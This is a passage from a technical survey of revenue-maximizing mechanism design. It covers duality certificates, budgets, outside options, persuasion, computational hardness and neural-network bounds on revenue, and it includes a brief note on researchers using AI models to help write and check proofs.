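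Devanur, Goldner and colleagues show that such chains can have any finite length. An infinite chain is impossible with three packages, because the stretches for A and B would shrink towards the same value, and posting that value as a price for everything would also be optimal.

| What the buyer privately knows | Number of options an optimal menu may need |
|---|---|
| a value for one good | 1 |
| a value and one of m deadlines | up to 2^m − 1 |
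| a value and one of the packages A, B and C | always finite, but without a common limit |
| a value and a quantity limit | no common limit |
| values for two additive goods | a continuum |

With three packages, the primal and dual values are still equal and the optima still exist. The dual certificate probably has no closed form, but Devanur, Goldner and colleagues can describe its structure and use it to compute an optimal menu.

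### Dual variables that depend on the other bidder

In Myerson's auction for one good, each bidder's virtual value depends only on that bidder's own distribution, so the seller can solve the dual problem for each bidder separately and combine the solutions. Weinberg and Zhou (2021) show in *Optimal Multi-Dimensional Mechanisms are not Locally-Implementable* that this method fails even if only one of two bidders has a private deadline.

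"Optimal Multi-Dimensional Mechanisms are not Locally-Implementable" examines how much one must know about the bidders' distributions to determine an optimal auction's outcome for a single list of reports. Suppose each bidder has on the order of n possible types, with values and probabilities specified to limited precision. An auction is locally implementable if about log n bits about each distribution are enough to determine that outcome. Stating a report takes roughly the same number of bits. Myerson's auction is locally implementable because it needs only one virtual value per bidder and one more number to set the price.

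In Weinberg and Zhou's construction, two bidders compete for one delivery. Bidder 1 needs it within one day or within two days, with equal probability, while bidder 2 always needs it within one day. All values are whole numbers from n² + 1 to n² + n + 2, and they are nearly equally likely, except that the lowest is less likely. A string of n zeros and ones slightly perturbs each bidder's distribution. The k-th digit affects the probability of the value n² + k + 1, but for bidder 1 only among two-day types.

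When both bidders have the same value above the lowest, their Myerson virtual values favour bidder 1 or tie, with one exception. If both strings have a one in the corresponding position, a two-day bidder 1 has a lower virtual value than bidder 2. There are two cases:

- If the strings have no one in common, a second-price auction that breaks ties in favour of bidder 1 is optimal. The multipliers between deadlines are zero.
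- If they do have a one in common, the Myerson virtual values would make a two-day bidder 1 lose a tie that a one-day bidder 1 wins. Bidder 1 would then sometimes claim a one-day deadline. Preventing this requires a positive multiplier at the highest value, which changes bidder 1's virtual values at all lower values.

Suppose both bidders report the lowest value and a one-day deadline. In every optimal auction, bidder 1 is certain to win in the first case and never wins in the second. Determining the outcome therefore reveals whether the strings have a one in common. If two people hold one string each, they must exchange at least n bits to be sure of the answer, and on the order of n bits even to be right two thirds of the time. For n = 1,000, stating a value takes about ten bits, but being sure of the outcome takes at least a thousand.

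The theorem rules out any method that computes optimal dual variables for each bidder separately. Solving the single-bidder problems would not help, since the optimal mechanism for either bidder alone is always a price of n² + 1. The same holds if bidder 1 has a publicly known budget instead of a deadline. Because the problem is a finite linear program, the primal and dual both have optimal solutions, with equal values, and Weinberg and Zhou write down an optimal dual solution for both the deadline and budget cases. They leave open whether some locally implementable auction always comes close to the best revenue.

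### Outside options that depend on the type

If a buyer can go elsewhere, participation requires u(x) ≥ w(x), where w(x) is type x's utility from the outside option. This constraint may bind for types in the middle of the range, not only for the lowest type.

Suppose the value of a single good is uniform on [0, 1], and a rival sells a half chance of the good for 0.1. A buyer with value x then has an outside option worth w(x) = max{0, x/2 − 0.1}. A seller who offers only the good does best by charging 0.30, which earns 0.18. Buyers with values between 0.2 and 0.4 go to the rival. The seller earns more by matching the rival's lottery and selling the good for 0.35. Buyers with values between 0.2 and 0.5 then take the lottery and those above 0.5 take the good, so revenue is 0.3 · 0.1 + 0.5 · 0.35 = 0.205.

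The proof that this is optimal needs an additional multiplier measure η on the participation constraints. Let μ₀ be the transformed measure without the point mass at the lowest type, so that revenue is ∫ u dμ₀. Since u ≥ w, every nonnegative measure η satisfies

∫ u dμ₀ ≤ ∫ u d(μ₀ + η) − ∫ w dη.

If η has total mass 1, the positive and negative parts of μ₀ + η have equal mass, and the cost of transporting one onto the other bounds the first term on the right. In the basic model, η is the unit of mass at the lowest type. Here it has density 2 on the types from 0 to 1/2, exactly those for which u = w, and it cancels the negative mass of μ₀ there. Moving the unit of mass at 1 onto the upper half still costs 1/4. Since ∫ w dη is 0.045, the bound is 0.25 − 0.045 = 0.205.

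The upper bound also holds for several goods, but η must now be found as well. Jullien (2000) guesses where participation binds, solves the problem for that guess and then verifies the result. Augias and Uhe (2025), in *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals*, avoid guessing multipliers when the type is a single number. They study the set of all convex functions that lie between two given convex functions and have slopes within given limits. Since revenue is linear in u, some extreme point of this set is optimal, and they describe all the extreme points.

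Each of them consists of straight segments and stretches where it equals one of the two bounding functions. Augias and Uhe give sufficient conditions for a candidate of this form to be optimal. These conditions require convex dominance on each piece separately, much like the region test for finite menus. Augias and Uhe use them to show that posted prices can be suboptimal with a single good when outside options are rich enough.

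Augias and Uhe consider the problem out of reach with several goods, except in the case Rochet and Choné treat, which has a single outside product. McCann and Zhang also allow one outside product, such as public transport for a car buyer, and the participation constraint then binds in a single region at the bottom of the type space. With more outside options, the duality theorem for additive goods no longer guarantees equality or attainment, and nobody has a general way to find η.

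*Screening with Product Mismatch* (2026) describes a model by Rochet and Lars Stole in which buyers privately know both their taste for quality and the value of their outside option. The outside option affects only whether they buy. The profit from buyers with taste x is the profit per sale times the share whose outside option is worth less than u(x). This product is not linear in u, so the seller's profit is not the integral of u against a fixed measure.

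### Information about other buyers' values

A bidder for an oil field may have test results that also matter to rival bidders. A buyer's own report then does not determine that buyer's value. Philippe Jehiel and Benny Moldovanu proved in 2001 that, when such information has several dimensions, generically no mechanism can implement the efficient allocation, which gives the goods to those who value them most. *Combinatorial Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* (2019) stresses that this holds even if truth-telling only has to be best for each buyer on average over the others' information.

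An extreme case shows why. Bidder A knows both A's own value s and bidder B's value r, while B knows neither. A's preferences do not depend on r, so all types of A with the same s must get the same utility u(s). As in Rochet's characterization, u is convex, and its slope at almost every s equals the probability that A gets the good, so this probability cannot depend on r. But efficiency requires A to get the good exactly when s exceeds r.

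If s and r are independent and uniform on [0, 1], the efficient allocation creates an average value of 2/3. A mechanism can achieve at most 5/8, which it does by giving A the good whenever s is above 1/2.

This impossibility concerns efficiency, not revenue. In the same example, the seller's best mechanism offers A the good for 3/4 and, if A declines, sells it to B for 1/2, B's expected value. This mechanism earns 9/16, and a short virtual-value calculation proves it optimal. With finitely many types, maximizing revenue remains a linear program with an exact dual even if values depend on other buyers' information. But Rochet's description of each buyer by a convex function of that buyer's own values no longer works in general, and neither does the transformed measure built on it.

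*Data-Driven Mechanism Design* (2024) gives an example of the impossibility with two agents who have private preferences as well as private signals about a common state of the world. Efficiency would require payments based on the harm each agent's report does to the other if only the preferences were private, and a different kind of payment if only the signals were private. Payments that depend only on the agents' reports can't satisfy both requirements.

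## Utilities that jump and optima that do not exist

For a buyer with additive values, IC makes u 1-Lipschitz, so a small change in type changes utility only slightly. The utility of a buyer with limited cash can jump, because one more cent may let them afford a product they value highly. When utilities or payoffs jump, the primal and dual values often remain equal, but one of the two problems may have no optimal solution.

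### Where the proofs use continuity

The proof that an optimal mechanism exists starts with a sequence of mechanisms with increasing revenue and uses the Lipschitz bound shared by all utility functions to extract a subsequence whose utility functions converge uniformly. Boundedness alone would not be enough, because the functions sin(nx) all lie between −1 and 1, yet no subsequence of them converges almost everywhere. Revenue also converges along the subsequence, because the revenues of two mechanisms differ by at most the largest difference between their utility functions times the total mass of μ.

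The Fenchel–Rockafellar proof also relies on continuity because it works with continuous functions h(x, y) of pairs of types. On a closed and bounded box, the continuous linear functionals on such functions are exactly the finite signed measures, which is why the dual variable is a transport plan. If the proof had to admit functions that jump, it would also have to admit functionals that no measure represents. The theorem also requires a point at which one of its convex functionals is continuous, and the constant function h = 1 is such a point.

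A jump in the seller's cost causes no problem. Daskalakis and colleagues note that unit supply is a discontinuous production technology, with zero cost up to one unit and infinite cost beyond it. In the duality theorem, this jump appears only as a limit on the slope of u.

### Transport costs that jump

Beiglböck and Schachermayer (2008), in *Duality for Borel measurable cost functions*, give a simple transport problem without an optimal plan. Supply and demand are both uniform on [0, 1]. Moving a unit from x to y costs (x − y)² if the two points differ, but leaving it in place costs 1. Shift all mass to the right by a small ε, and carry the part that would leave the interval back to the start. The total cost is

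(1 − ε)ε² + ε(1 − ε)² = ε(1 − ε),

which tends to zero with ε. No plan costs exactly zero, because mass that does not move costs 1 per unit. The dual problem still has a solution, since prices of zero everywhere prove that no plan costs less than zero. The two values are equal, but only the dual optimum exists.

If the cost jumped down rather than up when the distance moved reached zero, the limit of a sequence of plans could not cost more than the plans approaching it, and an optimal plan would exist. Such costs are called lower semicontinuous.

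A gap between the two values requires infinite costs. Suppose that moving mass to the left is free, leaving it in place costs 1, and moving it to the right is impossible. Suppose also that supply and demand have the same average position. Then no mass can move left either, so the only possible plan leaves everything in place and costs 1. The haulier's price at each shop may not exceed the price at any bakery to its right, however close, so the haulier's profit is at most zero. The best lower bound from these prices is therefore 0, although the true cost is 1.

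| Transport cost | Equal values | Optimal plan | Optimal prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| continuous, on compact spaces | yes | yes | yes |
| lower semicontinuous, possibly infinite | yes | yes | not always |
| any finite measurable cost | yes, if some plan has finite cost | not always | yes, in a weak sense |
| infinite on a large set | not always | not always | not always |

The first row is the standard theorem in Fahli and Galichon, and the other rows come from Beiglböck and Schachermayer. The "weak sense" in the third row means that the prices may not individually have finite integrals. *A General Duality Theorem for the Monge–Kantorovich Transport Problem* (2009) also notes that integrable optimal prices require additional conditions on the cost.

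In the selling problem, the transport plan certifies that a mechanism is optimal, and u corresponds to the prices. The seller would therefore have no optimal mechanism if the prices did not exist, and no proof that an optimal mechanism was optimal if the plan did not exist.

### Buyers with a hard budget

Suppose a buyer values a single good at v and has a budget B. Any payment above B gives the buyer a utility of −∞.

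If the seller knows the budget B, the type is still v, and u is still a convex function of v. The budget adds the constraint v·u′(v) − u(v) ≤ B, which is linear in u. Higher types pay more, so the constraint need only be imposed at the highest type, which adds one multiplier to the dual.

For example, let the value be 1 or 4 with equal probability, and let every buyer have a budget of 2. As with the two-day customers in the earlier deadline example, a menu offering a two-thirds chance of the good for 2/3, or the good for certain for 2, earns 4/3, while the best posted price within the budget earns 1. This menu is optimal. Any mechanism for one good amounts to a random price, and a buyer with value 4 accepts every price worth charging. That buyer's expected payment is therefore the average price, so the average price is at most 2. If R(p) is the revenue from a fixed price p, then R(p) − p/3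 never exceeds 2/3, so revenue is at most 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3. A public budget can thus make lotteries useful even with one good, but the primal and dual values stay equal and both optima exist.

The problem is harder with several bidders who have public budgets. *Optimal Auctions vs. Anonymous Pricing* (Feng, Hartline and Li, 2019) reviews the results. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jacques Robert proved in 1996 that an all-pay auction, in which losers also pay their bids, is optimal for identical bidders whose values are regular with a decreasing density. When bidders differ, a linear program finds the optimal auction, but no closed form is known. Weinberg and Zhou's result also means that even one public budget can prevent the seller from computing the dual variables bidder by bidder.

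With private budgets, the type is the pair (v, B), and the buyer's utility u can jump. Suppose the seller's only offer is the good at a price of 1/2. A buyer with value 1 gains 1/2 if B is at least 1/2, and nothing otherwise. This function of B is also not convex, because its value at 0.5 is 1/2, while the average of its values at 0.4 and 0.6 is only 1/4.

Lotteries can remove the jump. Suppose the seller charges 1/2 per unit of probability, so that a buyer with a budget of 0.2 can buy a 40 percent chance of the good. A buyer with value 1 and budget B then gets utility B if B is at most 1/2, and utility 1/2 if B is larger. The seller earns more, because buyers who could not afford the whole good now spend their budgets, and all others choose as before. But buyers must pay before the draw and may end up with nothing. If only winners paid, the 40 percent chance would cost a winner 0.5, which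 is more than the budget of 0.2. Utility is still not convex in B, since it is now a concave function with a kink at B = 1/2.

One can instead treat each budget B as a separate line of values v, as with deadlines. On each line, utility u is convex in v with slopes between 0 and 1, and payments are at most B. Across lines, u must not fall as B rises, since a richer buyer can claim to be poorer. If buyers cannot overstate their budgets, these conditions are equivalent to incentive compatibility within the budget. Jumps in u as B varies then do not rule out an optimum, because the proof uses monotonicity instead of continuity. By Helly's selection theorem, any bounded sequence of functions that increase in both v and B has a subsequence that converges almost everywhere. If values have a density, convexity in v ensures that revenue converges too.

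Mu'alem (2014), in *Monotonicity, Revenue Equivalence and Budgets*, finds a replacement for Rochet's theorem that covers any finite set of outcomes, for mechanisms without lotteries. The test draws an arrow from each outcome a to each other outcome a′ and gives it a length, which is the smaller of two numbers:

- the least amount by which any type that receives a prefers it to a′, counting only types with at least the smallest budget that ever obtains a′
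- the lowest value or budget among the types that receive a, which limits its price.

If buyers cannot overstate their budgets, suitable prices exist exactly when no closed cycle of arrows has a negative total length.

For example, when values and budgets lie between 0 and 1, a rule might deliver a good to everyone whose value and budget are both at least 1/2. The arrow from the good to nothing has length 1/2. The arrow back has length −1/2, because only types with a budget of at least 1/2 count, and among them those who get nothing have values below 1/2. The total is zero, and a price of 1/2 implements the rule. Rochet's original test would also count buyers with value 1 and no cash, so the second arrow would have length −1 and the test would wrongly reject the rule.

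If buyers can overstate their budgets, Mu'alem's condition is still necessary but no longer sufficient. In several settings, the seller can prevent overstatement with a small random change to payments, for instance by occasionally collecting the whole reported budget and charging less the rest of the time. Without budgets, an allocation rule typically determines payments up to one constant, but under Mu'alem's conditions the constant can differ for each budget level.

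Optimal mechanisms with private budgets are known mainly for one good. Feng and colleagues list three results:

- Yeon-Koo Che and Ian Gale (2000) solved the case of one buyer with declining marginal revenue. Their solution takes the form of a differential equation.
- Nikhil Devanur and Matthew Weinberg (2017) allowed any distribution for one buyer. They characterized the optimum by a linear program and constructed the solution with an algorithm.
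- Mallesh Pai and Rakesh Vohra (2014) solved the case of several identical bidders whose budgets are uniformly distributed.

A seller can avoid these calculations by posting a single price per unit of probability for all bidders. Feng and colleagues show that, if values are regular, this earns at least 1/e (about 37 percent) of the optimal revenue when budgets are public and at least 1/(3e) (about 12 percent) when they are private. The private-budget bound also requires budgets to be independent of values and to have a monotone hazard rate, which rules out heavy tails.

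### Sellers who control what buyers know

Payoffs can also jump when the designer decides what buyers learn. Suppose a product works with probability 0.3, and a buyer will pay a fixed price of 1 if the probability is at least 1/2. The seller can commit to publishing the result of a test. The best test leaves buyers with a belief of exactly 1/2 in 60 percent of cases and reveals a defect in the rest, so the seller earns 0.6 on average. If r is the buyer's belief that the product works, revenue is at most 2r. Since r must average 0.3, no test can earn more than 0.6 on average.

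If indifferent buyers refuse, the seller can get as close to 0.6 as desired, but never reach it, by aiming for a belief slightly above 1/2. The bound of 2r still proves that 0.6 is the supremum, just as the transport problem with a jump has a certificate even though no optimum exists.

Revenue also jumps at a posted price in the basic model, where the jump is harmless because a buyer's value equals the price with probability zero. But a seller who controls information concentrates beliefs exactly where the payoff jumps. *Information Intermediaries in Monopolistic Screening* (Kyriazis and Lou, 2026) studies a related problem in which a seller posts a menu and a reviewer then informs the buyer. The reviewer cares about both the buyer's surplus and high quality. Surplus is a continuous function of the buyer's expected value, but quality jumps wherever the buyer switches to a better product.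 To keep the problem tractable, Kyriazis and Lou allow the seller only finitely many products. This restriction does not hurt the seller if the reviewer's bias is strong, but as the bias disappears, the best menu includes more and more products, approaching a continuum.

Economists call the choice of what others learn Bayesian persuasion. Dworczak and Kolotilin (2024), in *The persuasion duality*, set out its general duality theory. Let ω be the unknown state of the world, ρ₀ the prior belief about it, and V(ρ) the designer's expected payoff when the buyer's belief is ρ. The designer chooses a distribution of beliefs whose average is ρ₀. The dual is to choose a price p(ω) for each state so as to

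minimize ∫ p dρ₀ subject to ∫ p dρ ≥ V(ρ) for every belief ρ.

In the example, the prices are 2 for a product that works and 0 for one that does not. The roles are reversed from the selling problem, because the designer now arranges mass and a function of the state is the certificate.

Dworczak and Kolotilin assume a compact set of states and prices that are Lipschitz functions of the state. Their conditions separate equality from attainment:

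- If V is bounded and takes the higher value wherever it jumps (upper semicontinuity), the primal and dual values are equal and an optimal signal exists.
- An optimal price function exists if and only if the designer's best payoff has bounded steepness at ρ₀. This means that changing the prior to ρ raises the best payoff by at most a constant times the cost of transporting ρ₀ to ρ.

Bounded steepness holds if V is Lipschitz, or if there are finitely many states and each has positive prior probability.

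Their *Online Appendix* (2023) contains an example in which the second condition fails. The state is uniform on [0, 1]. The designer earns 1 if the buyer assigns probability 1/2 to each of the states 0 and 1, and 0 otherwise. Since these two states have probability zero, the designer earns 0 with every signal. The dual problem is to find a nonnegative Lipschitz function p with p(0) + p(1) ≥ 2 and the smallest possible integral. A function that falls linearly from 1 to 0 within a distance 1/n of each end has an integral of 1/n, so the dual value is also 0. But no Lipschitz function attains it, because p must be positive near at least one end, so its integral is positive.

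Moving the outermost ε/2 of the prior's mass at each end to the end point has a transport cost of ε²/4 and raises the best payoff to ε. The gain is therefore twice the square root of the transport cost. Kleiner and Manelli had to rule out such steep growth in their proof for the selling problem, and they did so by repairing utility functions.

Several repairs are possible:

- Replace the interval with N equally likely states that include 0 and 1. The best payoff becomes 2/N, and prices of 1 at the two ends and 0 elsewhere prove it. The error is 2/N.
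- Allow prices to jump. A price of 1 at both ends and 0 in between has an integral of 0 and satisfies every constraint. Weak duality still holds, but the theorem no longer guarantees that optimal prices exist in general.
- Replace V with a slightly higher Lipschitz payoff. Its optimal prices are also valid for V, and the resulting bound can be as close to the optimum as desired. The *Online Appendix* uses such approximations to prove that there is no gap when V depends only on the average state.

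An earlier draft, *The Persuasion Duality* (2019), allowed all continuous prices, which covers a few more cases. For example, if V(ρ) is the expected value of √ω, the only optimal price function is √ω, which is continuous but infinitely steep at zero. *Persuasion with Non-Linear Preferences* (2022) instead proves attainment by compactness. It assumes that the payoff functions are continuous in the action and the state, and keeps the multipliers within a fixed interval. All candidate price functions then share one bound on how quickly they vary, much as utility functions share a Lipschitz bound in the selling problem.

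If the payoff V depends only on the average state and is Lipschitz, optimal prices for states extend to a convex, continuous price function for averages. If V jumps, such an extension may not exist, even when there are optimal prices for states that are Lipschitz. The *Online Appendix* gives an example in which averages fill a solid cylinder. On lines along its surface near one special state, the optimal price is 1 on an initial stretch and again at the far end. Convexity then forces the price to be 1 along each whole line, but it is 0 at the special state, so it cannot be continuous there. This difficulty does not arise for functions of one variable.

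*Persuasion in Lemons Markets* (Di Giovan Paolo and Higueras, 2025) describes a problem that the existing theorems do not cover. Sellers know the quality of their own goods, and buyers pay the average quality of what is on offer. Suppose quality is 0 or 1, with costs of 1/8 and 1/2 respectively. If half the goods in a group have high quality, the price is 1/2 and everyone trades. If slightly fewer do, the price falls below 1/2 and the sellers with high-quality goods leave. The price then drops to zero and trade stops. A designer who publishes information about quality to maximize trade therefore has a payoff that jumps from full trade to none.

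This payoff violates the regularity conditions of earlier transport results, so Di Giovan Paolo and Higueras cannot apply them directly. They use complementary slackness to guess which sellers to group together, then construct dual multipliers to verify the guess. When the designer cares more about trade by sellers with high-quality goods, the best policy reveals the lowest qualities, which then do not trade. It pairs each remaining type whose cost exceeds its quality with exactly one type whose quality exceeds its cost. This method needs only weak duality, but each kind of payoff requires new multipliers.

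### A certificate without a mechanism

An optimal mechanism may not exist even if u is continuous. Kash and Frongillo consider a seller who can deliver a single good with any probability below 1, but not with certainty. If the buyer's value is uniform on [0, 1], the seller can offer the good with probability 1 − ε at a price of (1 − ε)/2 and earn expected revenue of (1 − ε)/4, which approaches 1/4 as ε shrinks but never reaches it.

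The dual problem doesn't change, because it depends on the supremum of the possible fall in utility between two types, and excluding probability 1 leaves that supremum the same. The plan that attains the dual value of 1/4 in the ordinary problem is still optimal. Complementary slackness with this plan requires utility to have a slope of exactly 1 on the upper half of the types, which no available mechanism achieves. Allowing probability 1 restores the optimum. If the seller cannot deliver with certainty, stopping at 1 − ε loses a share ε of revenue.

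A buyer can also have no best choice because the menu leaves out a limit of its options. Suppose a seller offers the good with any probability q below 1 at a price of q²/2. A buyer with value x < 1 chooses q = x, but a buyer with value 1 has no best choice. Adding the good with certainty at a price of 1/2 gives that buyer one. The new option doesn't raise the utility any buyer can get, since the other options already came arbitrarily close to it, so it gives no buyer a new reason to misreport their value.

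Closing the set does not help if the seller can deliver unlimited amounts at no cost. Kash and Frongillo point out that selling more is then always better, so no optimal mechanism exists. Revenue is unbounded, and no transport plan has finite cost. Rising production costs, as in Rochet and Choné's model, make the problem finite.

### Atoms and unbounded values

When the distribution of types is irregular, utility functions remain continuous, but the transformed measure may not represent revenue, or revenue may have no maximum.

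If a type has positive probability, revenue depends on the slope of u at that type, and no finite measure can express this slope as an integral of u. Spreading the probability over a short interval shows why. If a single good has a value uniform on [0.99, 1], the transformed measure has mass +100 at the top, −99 from the boundary term at the bottom, −2 spread over the interval, and the usual +1 at the lowest type. As the interval shrinks, the masses at its ends grow without limit.

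If there are only finitely many types, a finite linear program avoids the problem. For a mixture of atoms and a density, the seller can smooth the distribution, and a discount limits the loss. Suppose smoothing moves each type x to a type y at an ℓ₁ distance of at most ε. Take the best menu for the old distribution and reduce every price by a share δ. If x chose an option with price t and y now chooses one with original price t′, adding their two incentive constraints gives

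δ(t − t′) ≤ ε.

Each buyer therefore pays at most δt + ε/δ less than before. If no buyer values all the goods together at more than M, choosing δ = √(ε/M) keeps the loss to at most 2√(εM). The same argument works in reverse, so a certificate for the smoothed distribution also bounds revenue for the original distribution, to within this error. With M = 1 and ε = 0.0001, the error is at most 0.02.

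When values are unbounded, an optimal mechanism may not exist. In the earlier example with density 1/(1 + x)², a price p earns p/(1 + p), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. As p grows, the utility functions max{x − p, 0} converge to zero at every type, but a mechanism that gives every type zero utility sells nothing and earns nothing. The revenue is lost in the limit because it comes from ever higher types. A price of 99 still earns 99 percent of the supremum. With heavier tails, there may be no such near-optimal price. If a buyer's value exceeds p with probability 1/√(1 + p), for example, revenue grows without limit as p rises.

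An optimal mechanism can exist even when values are unbounded and have power-law tails. In their work on the relaxed dual, Daskalakis and colleagues give an example of two goods whose values follow different power-law distributions and for which selling only the grand bundle is optimal.

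## Computing mechanisms and bounds

If each good has finitely many possible values, the seller's problem is a finite linear program. A computer can in principle find an optimal mechanism and an optimal dual solution, but the program is often too large to solve in practice.

### The size of the linear program

Suppose n buyers compete for m goods, and each good has k possible values. Each buyer then has k^m possible types, so there are k^(nm) profiles, each listing every buyer's type. Under DSIC, a mechanism must specify nm allocation probabilities and n payments for every profile. At every profile, each buyer must also prefer reporting truthfully to k^m alternatives, which are reporting any of the k^m − 1 other types and staying out. The dual has a multiplier for each of these constraints. The table gives the numbers for two buyers and two goods.

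| Values per good | Profiles | Variables | Incentive constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 96 | 128 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 60,000 | 2 million |
| 50 | 6.25 million | 37.5 million | 31 billion |

Jiang and colleagues could solve this program exactly with ten values per good, but not with twelve.

Under BIC, only average allocations matter for incentives, which shrinks the program to a size polynomial in k^m. The size still grows exponentially with the number of goods. A single buyer of 30 goods, each with two possible values, has more than a billion types, although 30 short lists describe the whole distribution.

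### Hardness for a single buyer

*The Complexity of Optimal Mechanism Design* (Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos, 2012) proves that finding an optimal mechanism is #P-hard, even for one additive buyer whose values for the goods are independent, with two possible values per good. This means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it could also be used to count the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding a subset of a list of integers that adds up to a given target. Unless P = NP, the large program therefore has no polynomial-time shortcut in general.

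The theorem covers auctions of every format, including those whose rules are short but hard to play. The computation time includes the time buyers need to work out their best choices, since otherwise the seller could leave the computation to them. For the proof, Daskalakis and colleagues relaxed the linear program and interpreted its dual as a minimum-cost flow problem. In a suitable family of examples, the optimal flow depends on the order of the subset sums of a list of integers, and finding a subset's place in that order means counting the subsets that come before it.

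Finding the best menu is #P-hard even without lotteries, as Chen, Matikas and colleagues (2017) proved in *On the Complexity of Simple and Optimal Deterministic Mechanisms*. The problem stays #P-hard when the seller already knows that the best such menu consists of one price per good and a discounted price for the grand bundle. *Optimal Pricing is Hard* (2015) shows that choosing between just two candidate mechanisms can be hard, because computing the revenue from a bundle price means adding up the probabilities of exponentially many types.

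Hardness also makes it unlikely that every instance has a short certificate of optimality. If every instance had a menu and a dual solution whose values a computer could calculate and compare in polynomial time, then every problem in #P would reduce to questions whose "yes" and "no" answers both have short proofs, which complexity theorists do not expect.

### Two possible values per good

These hardness proofs need goods with different distributions. When values are independent and follow the same two-point distribution, Chen and colleagues found that a seller facing one buyer can do no better with any mechanism than by pricing each good separately and offering a discounted bundle. They also found that these prices are easy to compute. In this setting, Mertzanidis and Terzoglou found an explicit optimal BIC mechanism for any number of buyers and goods, and Liu and colleagues did the same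 for DSIC in October 2026.

Let each value be a with probability p and b otherwise, where b > a. If some buyer reports the high value b for a good, the seller can sell it at b to such a buyer and leave no rent on it. The remaining question is what to do with the c goods that every buyer reports as low. The answer depends on each buyer's exclusive count r, the number of goods that only this buyer reports as high. For that buyer, each of the c goods has the virtual value

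a − (b − a) · Pr[R > r] / (c · Pr[R = r]),

where R is the random number of high values among c + r goods. This expression rises with r, so all c goods go to the buyer with the largest exclusive count if the virtual value is positive. Otherwise the seller keeps them.

For example, suppose two buyers compete for two goods, each worth 1 or 2 with equal probability. If buyer 1 reports 2 for one good and all other reports are 1, the virtual value of the other good to buyer 1 is 1 − (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2, and buyer 1 gets both goods for 3. If every report is 1, the virtual value is 1 − (3/4)/(2 · 1/4) = −1/2, and the seller keeps both goods. Expected revenue is 3.125, compared with 3 from two separate Myerson auctions. Jiang and colleagues solved the linear program for values of 1/2 and 1 and got 1.5625, exactly half of 3.125.

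Truth-telling is best for each buyer. Given the rivals' reports, there are d goods that no rival reports as high. A buyer can take any of these goods for b each, or all of them for ad + (b − a)t, where the threshold t is the smallest exclusive count that outranks the rivals and makes the virtual value positive. A buyer could lower t by falsely reporting a high value for a good that a rival also reports as high, since this reduces the rival's exclusive count. Each such lie lowers t by at most one, which saves the buyer at most b − a, but the buyer also loses b − a by paying b for a good worth a.

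The proof of optimality uses the flow framework of Cai, Devanur and Weinberg and also shows that lotteries cannot increase revenue in this setting.

### Identical distributions with more values

Symmetry is no longer enough once the number of possible values can grow. The table shows what is known under DSIC when all values are drawn independently from one distribution.

| What can grow | Finding the optimum |
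|---|---|
| only the number of values | polynomial time |
| the number of goods or of buyers, but not both, with a fixed number of values | polynomial time |
| goods and buyers, with two values | polynomial time, by the auction above |
| values and buyers, with one good | polynomial time, by Myerson's auction |
| values and goods, with one buyer | #P-hard |
| values and buyers, with two goods | #P-hard |

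Liu and colleagues proved both hardness results, which leave open the case of three or more fixed values with many goods and many buyers.

The proof for one buyer starts from a tie between two prices. In an example with two goods, the buyer's value for each is independently 1.5 or 2.5 with equal probability. The grand bundle always sells at a price of 3, and sells with probability 3/4 at a price of 4. Expected revenue is 3 at either price, and no mechanism earns more.

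The construction then adds several values close to 2, each with a tiny probability. A buyer with two of these values would pay about 4 for the bundle. Small differences among the new values encode a list of integers, so the buyer accepts a price of 4 exactly when the two corresponding integers add up to at least some target. Revenue at the higher price therefore depends on how many combinations reach the target. Liu and colleagues adjust the distribution so that the higher price earns more exactly when this number exceeds a chosen threshold. Anyone who could always find the best mechanism could find the number by binary search over the threshold. With m goods instead of two, the number is #P-hard to compute.

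This argument would fail if some third mechanism could earn more than both prices. To rule that out, the proof measures how much revenue a mechanism loses on the original distribution relative to a random choice between the two prices. If the new values are rare enough, the mechanism can recover at most a quarter of this loss from them. One of the two bundle prices is therefore optimal among all mechanisms, and the only difficulty is determining which one.

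DSIC can make the optimum harder to compute than BIC does, besides sometimes earning less. With two goods and many buyers, each buyer has only k² types, and the best BIC revenue takes polynomial time to compute. Under DSIC, the seller must respect incentives separately for exponentially many lists of rivals' reports. In the construction that shows hardness, some buyers want both goods in roughly equal amounts, and others want only one. The scarcer good limits what a buyer of both can get. Which good is scarcer depends on whether the rivals who want only good 1 or those who want only good 2 have the larger sum of certain coefficients. As one coefficient varies, the optimal revenue bends wherever two such sums are equal, and the number of subsets with a given sum can be computed from the size of the bend.

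All these theorems concern exact optimization or, for two goods, errors that may be exponentially small. They do not rule out a fast algorithm that comes within one percent of the optimum.

According to the paper's section on AI use, the three researchers conceived the two-point auction and the one-buyer result and chose the key steps of both proofs, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Pro wrote out the details under their direction. The result for two goods developed from their ideas in long discussions with GPT-6 Pro, which did much of the technical work. The researchers also used GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to draft text, run numerical experiments and check proofs. They say they verified everything and take full responsibility for it.

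### Upper bounds from a neural network

Any feasible flow gives an upper bound on revenue, so a dual solution can be useful without being optimal. But multipliers that violate flow conservation even slightly give no bound. Jiang and colleagues avoid this problem by training a neural network that produces only feasible flows.

For each list of rivals' reports, the network chooses what share Π(u, w) of the mass at type u moves on to type w. The rest, at least some small ε, leaves the system. If ν(w) is the mass that enters at w from outside, the total mass μ(w) that passes through w satisfies

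μ(w) = ν(w) + Σ_u Π(u, w) μ(u).

Because some mass leaves at every type, these equations have exactly one solution, and it is nonnegative. The multiplier between u and w is then μ(u)Π(u, w). Flow conservation holds for any shares the network outputs, up to rounding error, so even an untrained network gives a valid bound, and training only tightens it.

Suppose a single buyer values a single good at 1 or 2 with equal probability. If a share s of the mass at type 2 flows to type 1, and all the mass at type 1 leaves the network, the virtual values are 2 for type 2 and 1 − s for type 1. The bound on revenue is then 1 + (1 − s)/2. At s = 0, it equals the buyer's average value of 1.5. As s rises to 1, it falls to the optimal revenue of 1.

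The network works on a grid of types, while the values of interest are continuous. For uniform values, Jiang and colleagues carry the bound over by a step they call lifting. They round each value up to the next grid point, so that each grid point stands for a small cell of types. The flow between two grid points becomes a flow between their cells that connects types in the same relative position. The difference in values between two connected types is then the same as between the grid points, so the deduction for information rent does not change. The virtual value of a type is the virtual value at its grid point minus the distance by which rounding raised the value. (They also describe a version that spreads the flow evenly over the receiving cell, but the version with matching positions gives the formula they use.)

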